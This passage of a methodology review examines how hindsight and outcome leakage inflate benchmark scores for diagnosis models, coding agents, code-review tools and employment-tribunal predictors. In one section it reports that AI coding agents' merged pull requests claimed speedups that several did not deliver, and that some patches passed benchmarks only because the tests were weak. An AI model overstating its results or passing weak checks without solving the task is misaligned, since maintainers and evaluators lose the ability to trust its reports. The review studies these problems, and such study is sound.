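The four models scored 14.2 points higher with the rewritten summary and 19.8 points higher with the discharge history than with the presentation-time record. Zhu and colleagues found these gaps while exploring their data, after their planned tests of a different idea had failed. They therefore repeated the comparison on 1,091 other patients from the same collection, after setting a rule that both gaps had to be at least 5 points. The gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points. Their size depends on how the question is worded, since a different prompt reduced them to 10.0 and 7.1 points for the one model tested with it.

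Deleting diagnosis terms from all four versions lowered every score by 3 to 5 points and left the gaps unchanged. On a larger set of 1,760 summaries, the word-based classifier's accuracy changed by less than one point when Zhu and colleagues deleted diagnosis terms, and the same was true when they instead deleted words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay or the patient's history. When they deleted all of these at once, it still got 49.9% right, compared with 35.8% from the chief complaint alone.

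Replacing the terms that name the illness with a placeholder, instead of deleting them, raised the classifier's accuracy from 49.1% to 52.5%. Hager and colleagues used underscores as placeholders. Accuracy probably rose because the number and position of the placeholders show how often the doctor named the illness, which differs between illnesses. Using placeholders instead of deletions hardly affected the language models' results.

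The words the classifier relied on most were largely symptoms, synonyms and abbreviations. "Melena", the medical term for black stools, pointed to bleeding in the gut, and "flatus" to a blocked bowel. Zhu and colleagues invented a pair of texts to illustrate this. In the triage version, a 68-year-old woman comes in with "weakness", a fast pulse and low blood pressure, and has a history of high blood pressure and osteoarthritis. In the summary, she has had two days of black, tarry stools, feels lightheaded when she stands up, and takes ibuprofen every day for her knee. The summary doesn't mention the bleeding by name, so it would pass any filter that looks for the name.

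### Why the gap is an upper bound

A doctor in the emergency department would probably have asked the woman about her stools. If she had mentioned them, a note of that conversation would be fair input, but MIMIC-IV does not include the notes emergency doctors wrote at the time. The summary may mention the stools because she reported them on arrival, or because its author knew about the bleeding and went back to pick them out. Nobody can tell which from the text, so Zhu and colleagues call the whole gap an upper bound on hindsight.

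The earlier arithmetic divided a score gap into later evidence and leakage. When the gap is measured against triage notes, part of it comes from evidence that existed at decision time but that nobody saved in the database. Without that evidence, the measured score at decision time is lower than it would be if the doctor or model had access to the conversation with the patient.

That component could be large. Models given the presentation-time record did only 0.2 points better than models given just sex and chief complaint, which is well within the margin of error, so adding vital signs, a pain score and a list of past illnesses did not measurably help. The comparison is therefore between a full account of the illness and little more than a single word like "weakness". Doctors don't diagnose from so little, so the 14.2- and 19.8-point gaps are a poor guide to how far a fair test would fall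 below a benchmark score.

Strictly, an upper bound also requires a baseline free of hindsight, and this baseline takes its list of past illnesses from the discharge summary. A diagnosis term appears in 32% of the presentation-time records, and some of these terms name chronic conditions that the patient already had on arrival. The hindsight in the baseline probably matters little, because the list didn't improve the score.

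The differences between illnesses fit either explanation. The rewritten summary helped most with conditions that doctors usually confirm with a scan or a procedure, such as a blocked bowel (48 points), an abdominal hernia (45) and a stroke caused by a clot (34). It did not help with headache, nausea or unexplained chest pain, where the complaint is already the diagnosis. Someone who writes the summary after seeing the scan can choose details that match it. But a patient with a blocked bowel may well have told the triage nurse that they couldn't pass gas, and the nurse may have written only "abdominal pain".

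Five models took both tests. When they had no examinations, the rewritten summary raised their scores by 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they acted as agents and could order a physical examination, blood tests and the first scan, it raised their scores by 4.9 to 8.6 points. This suggests that part of the summary's advantage comes from ordinary evidence that an emergency department would find within hours. The advantage shrank for all five models, which matters more than the exact reduction because the tests also differed in other ways.

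Writing style explains little of the accuracy gap. When Zhu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the presentation-time record as a narrative, using the same instructions that had produced the summaries, accuracy rose by 1.5 points.

Only two neighbouring agents swapped places in the ranking between versions. This is more reassuring for anyone choosing a model than the results from Strasbourg or from whole hospital stays, where the ranking changed more. But the ranking was also more likely to hold here, because the six agents ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters and some were far apart in performance to begin with. It is unclear whether the ranking would hold among models of similar strength.

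### Tests that nobody ran

A benchmark that lets a model order tests needs an answer for every request, but hospitals run only the tests their doctors order. Schwethelm and colleagues built a second benchmark, with 10,000 cases and 19 illnesses, in which the software reports a result as unavailable if the test wasn't run. The larger models diagnosed 82–88% of the cases correctly. They were given the list of 19 illnesses, and the researchers had picked cases with enough evidence for a diagnosis, such as an electrocardiogram for a heart attack. The unavailable results may also help the models, because they show which tests the patient's doctors thought necessary.

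Other benchmarks use a language model to generate the missing result. DiagGym uses a model trained on hospital records, while SDBench uses an ordinary language model as a "gatekeeper" with access to the case file. Both simulators receive the final diagnosis, so they may produce results that fit it. Zhu and colleagues originally set out to test this possibility.

Researchers trained a statistical judge to recognise diagnoses from real laboratory results only, then tested it on simulated ones. If a simulator leaked the diagnosis, the judge should be more accurate on results generated with the diagnosis supplied. Across five simulators, supplying the diagnosis improved the judge's accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Real results were more informative than simulated ones in every setting. Gatekeepers preserved 16–62% of the diagnostic signal in real results, depending on the simulator and the judge,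 and the trained simulators preserved 70–84%. The patient's retrospective history left a small trace in the simulated results, although the diagnosis itself did not.

An agent may still do better with invented results. In a small analysis done after the fact, Zhu and colleagues looked at 175 patients with illnesses that blood and urine tests usually settle, such as kidney failure. The stronger of two agents put the right diagnosis among its top five 8.0 percentage points more often with the gatekeeper's inventions than with the patients' real results. The gain may come from the invented results being closer to the textbook, since real patients often have a normal value where a textbook would predict an abnormal one. The gatekeeper replaced 61% of these normal values with the textbook result when it had the full file, compared with 39% when it had only the chief complaint. The researchers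 treat this explanation as a hypothesis. Their audit covered only laboratory values. An invented scan report is free text, so a simulator given the diagnosis could include clues to it in many more ways.

### Published case reports

Case reports are easier to obtain than hospital records, and they raise no privacy problem. Their authors choose patients with instructive or puzzling illnesses, then tell the story in order and include the relevant details.

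In *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, Reese, Danis and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 75 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave it only the first doctor's presentation of each case, before any discussion of the diagnosis. Its list of suggested diagnoses included the right one in 38.7% of cases. The researchers then used software to extract the symptoms from each text and put them into a template, which produced sentences like "the patient presented with Splenomegaly and Cholelithiasis" (an enlarged spleen and gallstones). When GPT-4 was given these sentences instead, the figure fell to 10.7%.

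Reese and colleagues could not determine whether the drop came from lost information or lost style. When they added past illnesses, family history and treatments by hand, the model scored 13.3%. But by then OpenAI had replaced the version of GPT-4 they were using, and the new version scored only 21.3% even with the original narratives. The narrative control in the later audit suggests that information matters more than style, though it used different models, and ordinary emergencies instead of puzzles.

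They consider the bare list the more realistic test, since turning real hospital notes into a narrative of that quality would take many hours, if not days. The list is probably closer to what a doctor could type in, but it still depends on text written after the diagnosis, because the software could extract only symptoms that the case report's author had decided to include.

In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026) acknowledge as a limitation that doctors write case reports after the diagnosis is known, and the wording may foreshadow it. They used 392 reports from one journal and removed the assessment and the list of suspected illnesses from each. GPT-4 had named the right diagnosis first in 54.6% of these cases and among its first ten suggestions in 86.7%.

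One study used a small general-purpose language model to measure how predictable each suggested diagnosis was from the case text. Correct suggestions were more predictable than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.67. Checking whether the exact name of the diagnosis appeared in the text gave 0.50, no better than chance, so the 0.67 did not come simply from reports that contained the answer. It also does not prove that the reports foreshadowed the diagnosis, because ordinary symptoms make a diagnosis more predictable too, and the researchers did not check how predictable the same names would be after a different patient's case.

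### What models score with the record at admission

*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) moves the cut-off to the moment of admission instead of rewriting the case descriptions. The benchmark covers 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission to hospital, and the model receives only what the record contained at that moment. Half of the patients had spent more than about 4.6 hours in the department by then, so the record contains more than it did at triage. An electrocardiogram reading is available for 74% of visits and a radiology report for 65%.

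The information gathered in the extra hours improves prediction. Li and colleagues trained a small model on the benchmark, and its F1 was 0.51 with the full early record and 0.34 when they withheld everything except basic patient details and the chief complaint. The audit's finding that early information adds nothing therefore applies to triage notes, but not to the record at the end of an emergency work-up.

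The benchmark also has an unusual check on its reference diagnoses, which are the ones the hospital billed for the emergency visit. Some depend on findings that came later, such as the result of a bacterial culture. Scoring a model on these would be the reverse of leakage, because the model would have to name something nobody could have known yet. Li and colleagues had a language model compare all 242,729 diagnoses with the early record. It classed 32.7% as supported by a specific finding, 37.0% as partly supported and 30.4% as unsupported. The main score counts only the supported ones.

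This makes the test fairer, but also easier than a real shift. The test excludes about 34,000 visits because none of their diagnoses had even partial support, and a doctor on duty cannot skip those patients. The checking model was also given the diagnosis when it assessed the evidence, as were the four clinicians who reviewed a sample. At least three of the four agreed with the model in 76% of cases. Fischhoff's students rated a fact as more relevant when they knew the outcome it pointed to, and clinicians who know the diagnosis may do the same with a borderline scan.

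The table shows results on supported diagnoses. Every suggestion that matches none of them lowers precision.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| MedGemma-4B, a medical model | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Small model trained on the benchmark | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| A clinician, on 1,000 of the visits | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

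GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are no longer their makers' newest models, but they are far ahead of those in the audit. They found about four in five of the diagnoses that the early record supports. Their precision is low largely because their lists are long. The hospital billed about 1.4 diagnoses per visit, while Claude suggested 5.8, GPT-5.5 3.4 and the clinician 2.6. The bill omits illnesses that a doctor rightly considered and then ruled out, so the benchmark counts them as errors. The clinician's F1 was 0.31, which shows that this measure has little to do with competence.

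High recall may also come more from reading the diagnosis in the record than from working it out. In 43% of cases, the supported diagnosis appears word for word in the early record. In one example, the chief complaint is "SAH, Transfer", where SAH stands for subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and the scan report confirms it. This information is legitimate input because it was available at the time of the decision, but a model that returns "subarachnoid hemorrhage" tells the staff nothing new. The general-purpose models found 37–65% of the diagnoses that the record stated and 9–31% of those it didn't, while the clinician found 45% and 48%. These figures must use a stricter count than the table, since a model that found at most 65% of one group and 31% of the other could not have found 77% overall. They are still useful for comparing systems, and only the clinician did no worse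 when the record didn't state the diagnosis.

Even this cut-off lets in some information from after the decision. Li and colleagues dated each result by the time of the test, but radiology reports reached the record a median of 1.8 hours later. Including only results that staff could already read removed 19.3% of the radiology reports and lowered the trained model's F1 from 0.546 to 0.512. This loss is small compared with the effect of wrongly dated diagnoses in hospital models.

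For six dangerous conditions, including heart attack, sepsis and stroke, the clinician caught 78% of cases, and 44% of the clinician's warnings were right. Claude caught 85% of cases, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right. In a sample of 200 visits, it gave 46 warnings, while the hospital had recorded one of the six conditions in only 14 of the 200. The model trained on the benchmark was right in 78% of its warnings but caught only 54% of cases. Among dangerous conditions that the early record supported, this model caught 85%. Most of its misses were therefore illnesses not yet confirmed at admission, when a doctor has to decide whether to start treatment without confirmation.

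## Bug reports and code reviews that change after the fix

Hospitals rarely save every draft of a note, so researchers who test diagnosis models have to guess what the doctor knew at triage, but software projects do save their drafts. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) notes that open-source programmers once reviewed each other's code by email, which left no structured record. The websites that replaced email store successive versions of the code and the time of each comment, so a researcher can rebuild much of a software record as it stood on a given day. Downloading the finished record is easier, but it contains traces of the outcome.

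### The life of a code change

An *issue* is a bug report or request filed on a project's website, where people discuss it. *Evaluating Language Model Applications for Identifying Solution-Related Content in Issue Report Discussions* (Saha, Sun and Chaparro, 2025) describes an issue about the Firefox browser's address bar. Thirteen people wrote 37 comments on it. Several attempts at a fix failed, and the thread was inactive for nearly a year until a new developer took over.

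A programmer submits a fix as a *pull request*, a proposed change to the project's code with a description of what the change does. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows one pull request from start to finish. At 01:51 Devin, an AI coding agent, opened a pull request in the scheduling software Cal.com. According to the description, a function that had taken about 6 seconds to handle hundreds of date ranges now took 70 milliseconds. The change added 86 lines, deleted 24, and included a new test that failed if the function took more than two seconds. Three minutes later a maintainer, one of the people who control the project's code, suggested lowering the limit to one second. At 03:00 another maintainer approved the change and the first one *merged* it, making it part of the project. Nobody reported measuring the speed again.

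Other changes take much longer. Reviewers ask for alterations, the author uploads a revised version, and automated checks test it. This repeats until a maintainer merges the change or someone abandons it. Authors and reviewers argued for several months over one change to OpenStack, a cloud computing project, before abandoning it.

A record downloaded after all this differs in many places from what a reviewer saw on the first day.

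| Part of the record | At submission | After the change has closed |
|---|---|---|
| Code | First version | Last revision, and the merged version if there is one |
| Description | The author's first wording | The wording after any later edits |
| Number of revisions | One | The full count |
| Comments and participants | None, or only the author | Everyone who joined the discussion |
| Reviewers | Anyone chosen so far | Also those who joined later |
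| Labels | Few or none | Also those that maintainers added while handling it |
| Automated test results | Not in yet | Results for each revision |
| The author's past success rate | Based on changes already decided | May include changes decided since |

### Predicting whether maintainers will merge a change

A developer with 20 changes to review in a day would like to know which ones are likely to be merged. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Early prediction of merged code changes to prioritize reviewing tasks*, asked developers on three open-source projects whether they needed a tool that predicts this, and 59 of the 62 who replied said yes.

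The researchers then built a model from 34 features. These covered the size and spread of the change, the history of the files it touched, the author's record, the author's place in the network of people who review each other's work, and the wording of the description. They took the code only from the first version of each change, trained on earlier changes and tested on later ones. They also dropped changes whose descriptions contained "NOT MERGE" or "IGNORE", since the developers who submitted them already knew that nobody would merge them.

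Maintainers had merged 83% of the 166,215 changes in the data and 95% of those in the top fifth of the model's ranking. The model's average AUROC was 0.73. The past success rate of a change's author was among the most informative features.

That feature leaked later outcomes into the forecast. *Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews* (Islam et al., 2019) reports that the success rates Fan and colleagues calculated included changes merged after the change being predicted was submitted. Suppose a programmer submits one change on Monday and another on Wednesday, and a maintainer merges Monday's change on Friday. A forecast made on Wednesday can't count Monday's change as a success, because nobody knows yet whether it will be merged. Lera and colleagues avoided the same error with judges' win rates.

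Islam and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for using features as they stood when a change closed, such as the numbers of comments and participants, which are zero or close to it at submission. Their own tool, PredCR, uses 25 features, which they describe as computed at first submission, and reaches an average AUROC of about 0.85. Its strongest features come from the list of reviewers, which Fan and colleagues note can still change while a code change is open. The list is a fair input if it contains only the people chosen by the time of the forecast, but a list copied from the finished record could include people who joined because the change was already doing well.

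The researchers also ran PredCR at later points in the review. By the last revision its AUROC was 6–15% higher in relative terms, which would put it between 0.90 and 0.98. This increase does not require leakage, but by that stage the reviewers have already done most of the work the tool was meant to save. A study that tested only on last revisions would overstate the tool's first-day performance by that margin.

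Coding agents now submit many of these changes themselves. Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 pull requests in which one of six agents tried to make a program faster. Maintainers had merged 57% of those that were closed. The merge rate rose from 31–37% to 70% with the agent's track record in the project, and from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent pull requests that the project had merged before the new one opened. The track record and that share can both be known at submission. They found no such difference for the type of problem, the description, the tests or the measurements, but merged changes did delete a larger share of the lines they touched (0.26 against 0.15).

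A model could therefore forecast merges fairly well from a project's habits while learning little about whether the code is good. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged changes to check whether they sped up the program as claimed. Eighteen did, three fell short of the claim, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs the tests didn't cover. The "merged" label records a maintainer's decision, much as the sepsis label in hospital data depends on a clinician's suspicion.

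### Reports that somebody has tidied up

Developers also edit bug reports after users file them. Suppose a user files a report titled "Crash!!". A developer finds the cause, renames the report "PDF viewer crashes on pages without fonts", moves it from "General" to the PDF team's list and raises its severity. If a researcher then uses the closed report to train a model to choose the right team, the model's input includes a title that the developer wrote after identifying the team.

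*Be careful of when* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) is about time-related misuse of data from issue trackers, the systems that store bug reports. Dates in software records can also be wrong, so sorting by date doesn't entirely remove the problem.

Some tests of bug-report tools are too easy even without an outcome cue. For example, some tools check whether a new report describes the same bug as an older one. Researchers usually tested these tools on reports from a short period, which gave them few older reports to search. *Revisiting the Performance Evaluation of Automated Approaches* (2017) instead used all the reports in the trackers of Mozilla, Eclipse and OpenOffice, and showed that the usual tests overestimate how well the tools work. A later comparison, *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (2022), found that the age of the data and the choice of issue tracker also significantly affect measured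 accuracy.

In *bug localisation*, a tool ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain the bug. If the report already names the faulty file, the tool can identify it just by finding the name. Whether that makes the test unfair depends on who wrote the name and when. A file name in an error message that a user pasted into the report is a legitimate clue for the developers, but a developer's comment two weeks later that "the fault is in the cache module" gives the tool the answer.

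Such answers are most likely to appear in comments. Saha and colleagues used 356 Firefox issues in which researchers had labelled every comment. Of the 4,867 comments, 788 (16%, or about two per issue) proposed a solution, assessed one or described how someone had implemented it. In the address-bar issue, the comments on failed attempts were fair input for the developer who took over the issue a year later, but not for whoever picked it up first. One thread can therefore provide several fair tests, each with a different cut-off.

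### Repair tasks that contain the repair

Since 2024, many researchers have tested AI agents by asking them to fix bugs instead of predicting something about them. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, contains 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes the tests the developers wrote for the real fix.

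In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) checked by hand the successes of SWE-Agent with GPT-4, then at the top of the public ranking. They confirmed that 251 patches (code changes) had passed all the tests. For 82 of these, the issue or its comments already gave the solution. One issue from the mathematics library SymPy contained the exact code needed. The issue or its comments also gave the solution for 18 of 54 successes in SWE-bench Lite and 37 of 112 in SWE-bench Verified, two smaller selections from the benchmark. Human annotators had screened Verified for unclear issues and weak tests, but not for solutions in the text.

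They also found patches that were wrong, were incomplete, or changed the wrong part of the code, but passed only because the tests were weak. The table lists the two problems separately.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reported success | Without solutions in the text | Also without weak-test passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, full | 2,294 | 12.5% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 18.0% | 12.0% | 9.3% |
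| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 22.4% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

Aleithan and colleagues also give a final figure of 3.97% for the full set. This is lower than the 5.5% figure, apparently because it excludes 35 patches that the benchmark had marked as successes but whose logs did not confirm it.

Agents are now far better than these rates suggest, but the share of successes with a solution in the text still matters because other researchers used the same tasks for years. The middle columns probably overstate the effect, since they count every such success as a failure, though the agent might have solved some of those tasks without help. The published counts also cover only tasks that the agent solved. If a third of the tasks it failed also contained a solution, having the solution in the text made no difference to its chances.

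A solution in the issue is outcome leakage in the strict sense when someone added it to the thread after writing the fix. But people who report bugs sometimes propose a fix, and a developer assigned to the issue would read it. That text is available before the decision, so the fault is that the task tests copying instead of repair. The diagnosis benchmark with "SAH, Transfer" as a chief complaint had the same weakness. Aleithan and colleagues count both kinds of solution together.

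They then built a new set of 548 tasks from issues filed between November 2023 and August 2024, excluding any issue whose text contained a solution. After the same check by hand, SWE-Agent with GPT-4 solved 0.55% of the tasks. AutoCodeRover, another agent, solved 3.83% with GPT-4o, compared with 18.83% on the public ranking.

This is weak evidence about leakage, because several things changed at once. The tasks were different, and the models could not have seen the new ones in training, whereas 94% of the originals predated the models' training cut-offs. The researchers also excluded patches that passed only because of weak tests from the new results, while the public ranking includes them. Counting every patch that passed the tests, AutoCodeRover's rate on the new tasks was about 8%. By the same count, a simpler system with GPT-3.5 scored 3.6% on the new tasks and 0.17% on the old ones.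 Even after the manual check, its score on the new tasks was higher, at 0.55%, although Aleithan and colleagues write that all the models' scores dropped.

Later benchmarks address different parts of the problem, and *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) lists several. SWE-bench-Live and the first SWE-rebench keep adding recent issues, which models are less likely to have seen. In SWE-bench Pro, people add explicit requirements to each task, along with the names the new code must use.

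### Problem statements written from the fix

SWE-rebench V2 contains 32,079 tasks based on issues, in 20 programming languages, and more than 120,000 based on pull requests with no linked issue. Badertdinov and colleagues had a language model write the problem statements for the second group from each pull request's description and finished patch. Like the model that rewrote discharge summaries for DiagGym, this model had the answer in its input when it described the problem.

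The researchers told the model not to reveal the solution and filtered out suspicious statements. To check for remaining leaks, they produced statements for 509 SWE-bench Pro pull requests that already had reference statements, and another model compared the two versions. It found no extra implementation details in 392 of the new statements (77.0%), some in 117 (23.0%), and an outright solution in 12 of those 117 (2.4% of the total).

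The 23% could understate the amount of hindsight. The reference versions include the added requirements and names, so a detail from the fix that also appears there doesn't count as a leak. The check also looks only for details the model added. Real bug reports often contain false leads, such as a recent update that turns out to be irrelevant. Leaving them all out adds no leaked details, but it makes the bug easier to find, as leaving out the cable did in the safety officer's report.

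Some information from the fix has to stay in the task. If the developers' tests call a new function `parse_date` and an agent writes a correct function named `read_date`, the tests fail. A programmer on the project would not have this problem, because whoever writes the function also chooses its name. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore extract the names and formats that the tests rely on from the finished patch and supply them with the task. The agent learns something about how the developers organised their solution, but without these details correct solutions like this one would fail.

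Their filter for unclear issues may also be affected by hindsight. They tested a judge model on 1,699 issues that people had already rated. Given only the issue, the judge flagged 24% of those that people considered underspecified. Given the fix and its tests as well, it flagged 10%. Its flags were correct more often with the fix and tests (83% against 75%), so the researchers chose that version. The detection rate may have dropped because a vague report looks clear to a reader who has the solution.

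Badertdinov and colleagues intend the pull-request tasks for training agents and describe them as a lower-confidence resource. They did not train an agent on them, so their study doesn't show whether hints in the statements would cause lasting harm. An agent that learned to rely on the hints could do worse on real bug reports, as the invented court model did once the phrase "failed to establish" disappeared.

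### Which version a reviewing model sees

Tests of AI code review also use old pull requests. *Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 67,910 entries from 90 popular projects. A model has to judge whether a piece of changed code is acceptable, find the line that needs a comment, and write the comment. The reference answers come from what the human reviewers did.

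The model is given the code that a reviewer commented on, so the code dates from the time of the comment, but the pull request's description may be from later. Hu and colleagues downloaded everything in April 2025, from pull requests opened since January 2021, and such a download normally returns the latest wording. An author who changed approach during the review may have rewritten the description to match.

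One of the paper's examples shows how much a description can reveal. In a change to the web framework Svelte, the author writes that the implementation is open to discussion, "especially" a few lines that the description then quotes. The reviewer's comment is on the first of those lines. The model may fairly use this passage if the author wrote it at submission, but it is an outcome cue if the author added it after the reviewer objected. The final text doesn't show when it was written. Such pointers can't be common, however, because adding the description hardly helped the closed models (those available only through their makers' services) find the right line. Their first guess was correct 16.6% of the time with the description and 16.4% without it.

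The description changed how the closed models judged whether code was acceptable, but it didn't enable them to tell good code from bad. Half of the test entries were acceptable, and with the description the models' average accuracy was 49.7%. Judging from its published scores, GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict on about 82% of both the acceptable and the unacceptable entries. The models' average F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.62, and Hu and colleagues conclude that models need to know the purpose of a change, but a program that always gave the same verdict could reach 0.67. These models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may make better use of the description.

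The same weakness affects a practical result. A team at ByteDance used the benchmark to improve an internal review tool over 100 rounds, and the tool's average score on projects held back for testing rose from 23.8 to 38.5. About 12 of those 14.7 points came from judging whether code is acceptable, where a tool can gain a lot by changing its usual verdict.

Hu and colleagues also removed comments on code that the author later deleted or substantially changed, since such comments no longer apply to the final version. This filter depends on what happened after the review. When a reviewer spots a serious mistake, the author usually rewrites the line, so the comment is likely to be removed from the benchmark, while comments the author ignored stay in. The remaining comments may therefore poorly represent the ones that mattered most.

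Even without the filter, the benchmark treats human comments as the correct answers, so a model gets no credit for pointing out a real bug that every reviewer missed. The benchmark also scores a written comment by how closely its wording matches the reviewer's. Using the hospital bill as the answer key for diagnoses caused the same problem. Future benchmarks may also have fewer human comments to use. Qi and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that most pull requests from AI agents receive no human review.

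## Finding and masking the words that give the outcome away

Software researchers can often recover earlier drafts, but researchers who study British employment tribunals usually have only the judgment. They can still search it for words that reveal the outcome, measure how much a model depends on those words, and remove them.

The simplest check is a text search, which needs no model. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tests language models on court decisions from five countries, using labels that the courts publish with each decision. It also tests a program that searches the first 1,500 characters for the name of any possible answer and, if it finds none, gives the most common answer. The program got 96% right when distinguishing Dutch judgments from opinions by the Procurator General, a legal adviser to the Supreme Court, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. It got 84%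 right when identifying the type of French court, compared with 33%. A decision normally includes the name of its court and the type of document, so these tasks involve identifying a document rather than predicting an outcome.

One task asked the program how French cases ended, using only the facts section. It scored 32%, no better than always giving the most common outcome. This result rules out only outcomes stated by name in the text. Phrases such as "failed to establish" also give the outcome away, and it takes readers who know the field to spot them.

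### Marking cues in employment claims

Watson and colleagues applied the whole procedure to 33,158 claims from 13,253 Employment Tribunal judgments. The model's input for each claim was a few words naming it, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts about 80 words long. Language models had written both from the finished judgment. Each summary was therefore shaped first by a judge who knew the outcome and then by GPT-4, which had the outcome in its input.

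An expert with access to the full judgments recorded the outcomes of 1,128 test claims. Two law PhD students specialising in employment law then read only the short inputs given to the models, predicted each outcome and noted whether the text gave it away. The 26% share of leaky claims mentioned earlier comes from their notes.

The students did not know the outcomes, so hindsight could not affect their marks. But their instructions were narrow. The example of a leak was a summary saying that a claim "was struck out", and the students were to choose "none" if neither text explicitly stated the outcome. Watson and colleagues describe the marks as covering implicit cues too, but students who followed the instructions would have left many of those unmarked. They also could not mark facts that the judge left out. At best, the other 74% of claims are free of obvious cues.

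The researchers then compared the models' scores on marked and unmarked claims. Every model did better on the marked claims except one that used only single words, which scored 0.01 lower on them. Watson and colleagues suggest that this model missed the cues because most are phrases, such as "judgment for claimant". The other models benefit from something in the marked claims, but the comparison doesn't measure the leakage, because the marked claims may be easier to predict for other reasons.

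### The phrases a model relies on most

The best model in the study was one of the simplest. It gives each of 5,000 three-word phrases a weight for each outcome, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.623. DeepSeek, a large language model that was not trained on the claims, scored 0.47, or 0.54 when its instructions included five solved examples. Because the best model is so simple, researchers can list the phrases that most influence its predictions and check whether they give the outcome away.

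Watson and colleagues had DeepSeek sort the 5,000 phrases by whether they disclosed an outcome explicitly, implicitly or not at all, without showing it the model's weights. DeepSeek flagged 200 phrases (4%), and these were more likely than the others to have very large weights. "Claimant failed to" pointed to a loss and "unauthorised deduction from" to a win.

The second phrase, "unauthorised deduction from wages", may not give the outcome away, because it names a type of claim and a worker who is owed money would write it on the claim form. If wage claims succeed more often than others, a model can fairly use the phrase to predict the outcome when the claim is filed. Similarly, "was unfairly dismissed", another of the study's examples, can be the tribunal's conclusion or just the worker's allegation.

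A law professor and a law PhD candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases, ten from each of DeepSeek's categories. They agreed with each other on whether a phrase was a cue 73% of the time. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% of the phrases and with the professor on 53%, which is barely better than chance. Watson and colleagues argue that the list is still good enough, because the experiments need it to cover most of the strong cues and can tolerate some mistakes.

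However, the check gives very little evidence about how many cues the list missed, because only ten of the 30 phrases came from the 4,800 that DeepSeek had classified as harmless. If one in ten of those 4,800 were a cue, the list would have missed 480 cues, more than twice the number of phrases it contains.

### Training on cues alone and masking them

The researchers then ran three experiments with the phrase model and the list of 200 phrases. They trained a version on only those phrases, tested the original model with the phrases masked, and retrained the model after masking them.

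| Training text | Test text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 0.623 |
| 200 cue phrases only | 200 cue phrases only | 0.561 |
| Full | Cues masked | 0.609 |
| Cues masked | Cues masked | 0.616 |
| None (legal experts) | Full | about 0.51 |

The model that had only the 200 phrases beat experts who had read the whole input. The experts may still have been better at telling wins from losses than their score suggests, because macro-F1 gives a third of the weight to "other" outcomes, such as an order for more evidence, which make up only 12% of the claims. When legal experts predicted whole cases for *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, they scored 0.71 on wins and 0.80 on losses, ahead of every model, but 0 on "other". Those three scores average 0.50, almost the same as the experts' score here. Watson and colleagues give only a combined score for their experts, so this explanation is a guess.

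The 0.561 also looks too high to come only from the giveaways that the students marked. If the marked claims had the same mix of outcomes as the rest, a program that got every marked claim right and guessed at random between win and loss on the others would score about 0.53. The model with 200 phrases did better, even though it probably got some marked claims wrong. Some of the phrases must have helped with claims that neither student marked, either because they are subtle cues or because, like "unauthorised deduction from", they describe the claim.

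Masking the phrases at test time lowered the original model's score by 1.4 points, and the retrained model scored only 0.7 points below the original. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use shortcuts when these are available but still extract useful signal without them, so researchers can use judgments if they audit them first.

The differences are small for a test of this size. If accuracy changed by the same amount as macro-F1, 0.7 points would be about eight claims out of 1,128 and 1.4 points about 16. The researchers give no confidence intervals, and several claims often come from the same judgment, which adds to the uncertainty.

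Phrases that can score 0.561 on their own can be removed with little loss because the rest of the text carries much of the same information. Some of that information is probably legitimate, such as the type of claim, but some may be cues that the list missed. Three-word phrases also overlap, so "the claimant failed to establish" contains "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to establish". If the masking removes only the middle phrase from the model's features, the other two still give the same hint. A model retrained without the listed phrases would then learn to rely on the unlisted ones.

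### Why the surviving score is an upper estimate

In the earlier arithmetic, accuracy was 65% at decision time, 70% on post-hoc text without cues and 80% with them. Suppose a researcher finds and masks half of the cues, so that 20% of the texts still have one that is right 95% of the time. The score becomes

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.19 + 0.56 = 0.75.

Even with every cue masked, the score would be 5 points too high. Masking can remove leakage, but it leaves in the admission a manager made at the hearing, and it can't restore the facts the judge left out. So the masked score will normally be higher than the same kind of model would get from a text of similar length and detail written at decision time.

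That doesn't make it a limit on what anyone could predict in May. A lawyer with the whole claim form has details that an 80-word summary omits. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* warns that its summaries may leave out procedural facts that decide a case, such as a claim being filed too late. The summaries can also convey the judge's view through their tone, which a list of phrases won't catch.

Masking also can't remove what a large language model may have learned from the judgment, or from commentary on it, during training. Ovcharov looked for signs of this and found that all nine models were 0.3 to 3.0 points less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards. But the drop was no larger for models trained too early to have seen those decisions, so memorization probably isn't the main reason for it.

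### Masked text compared with text written beforehand

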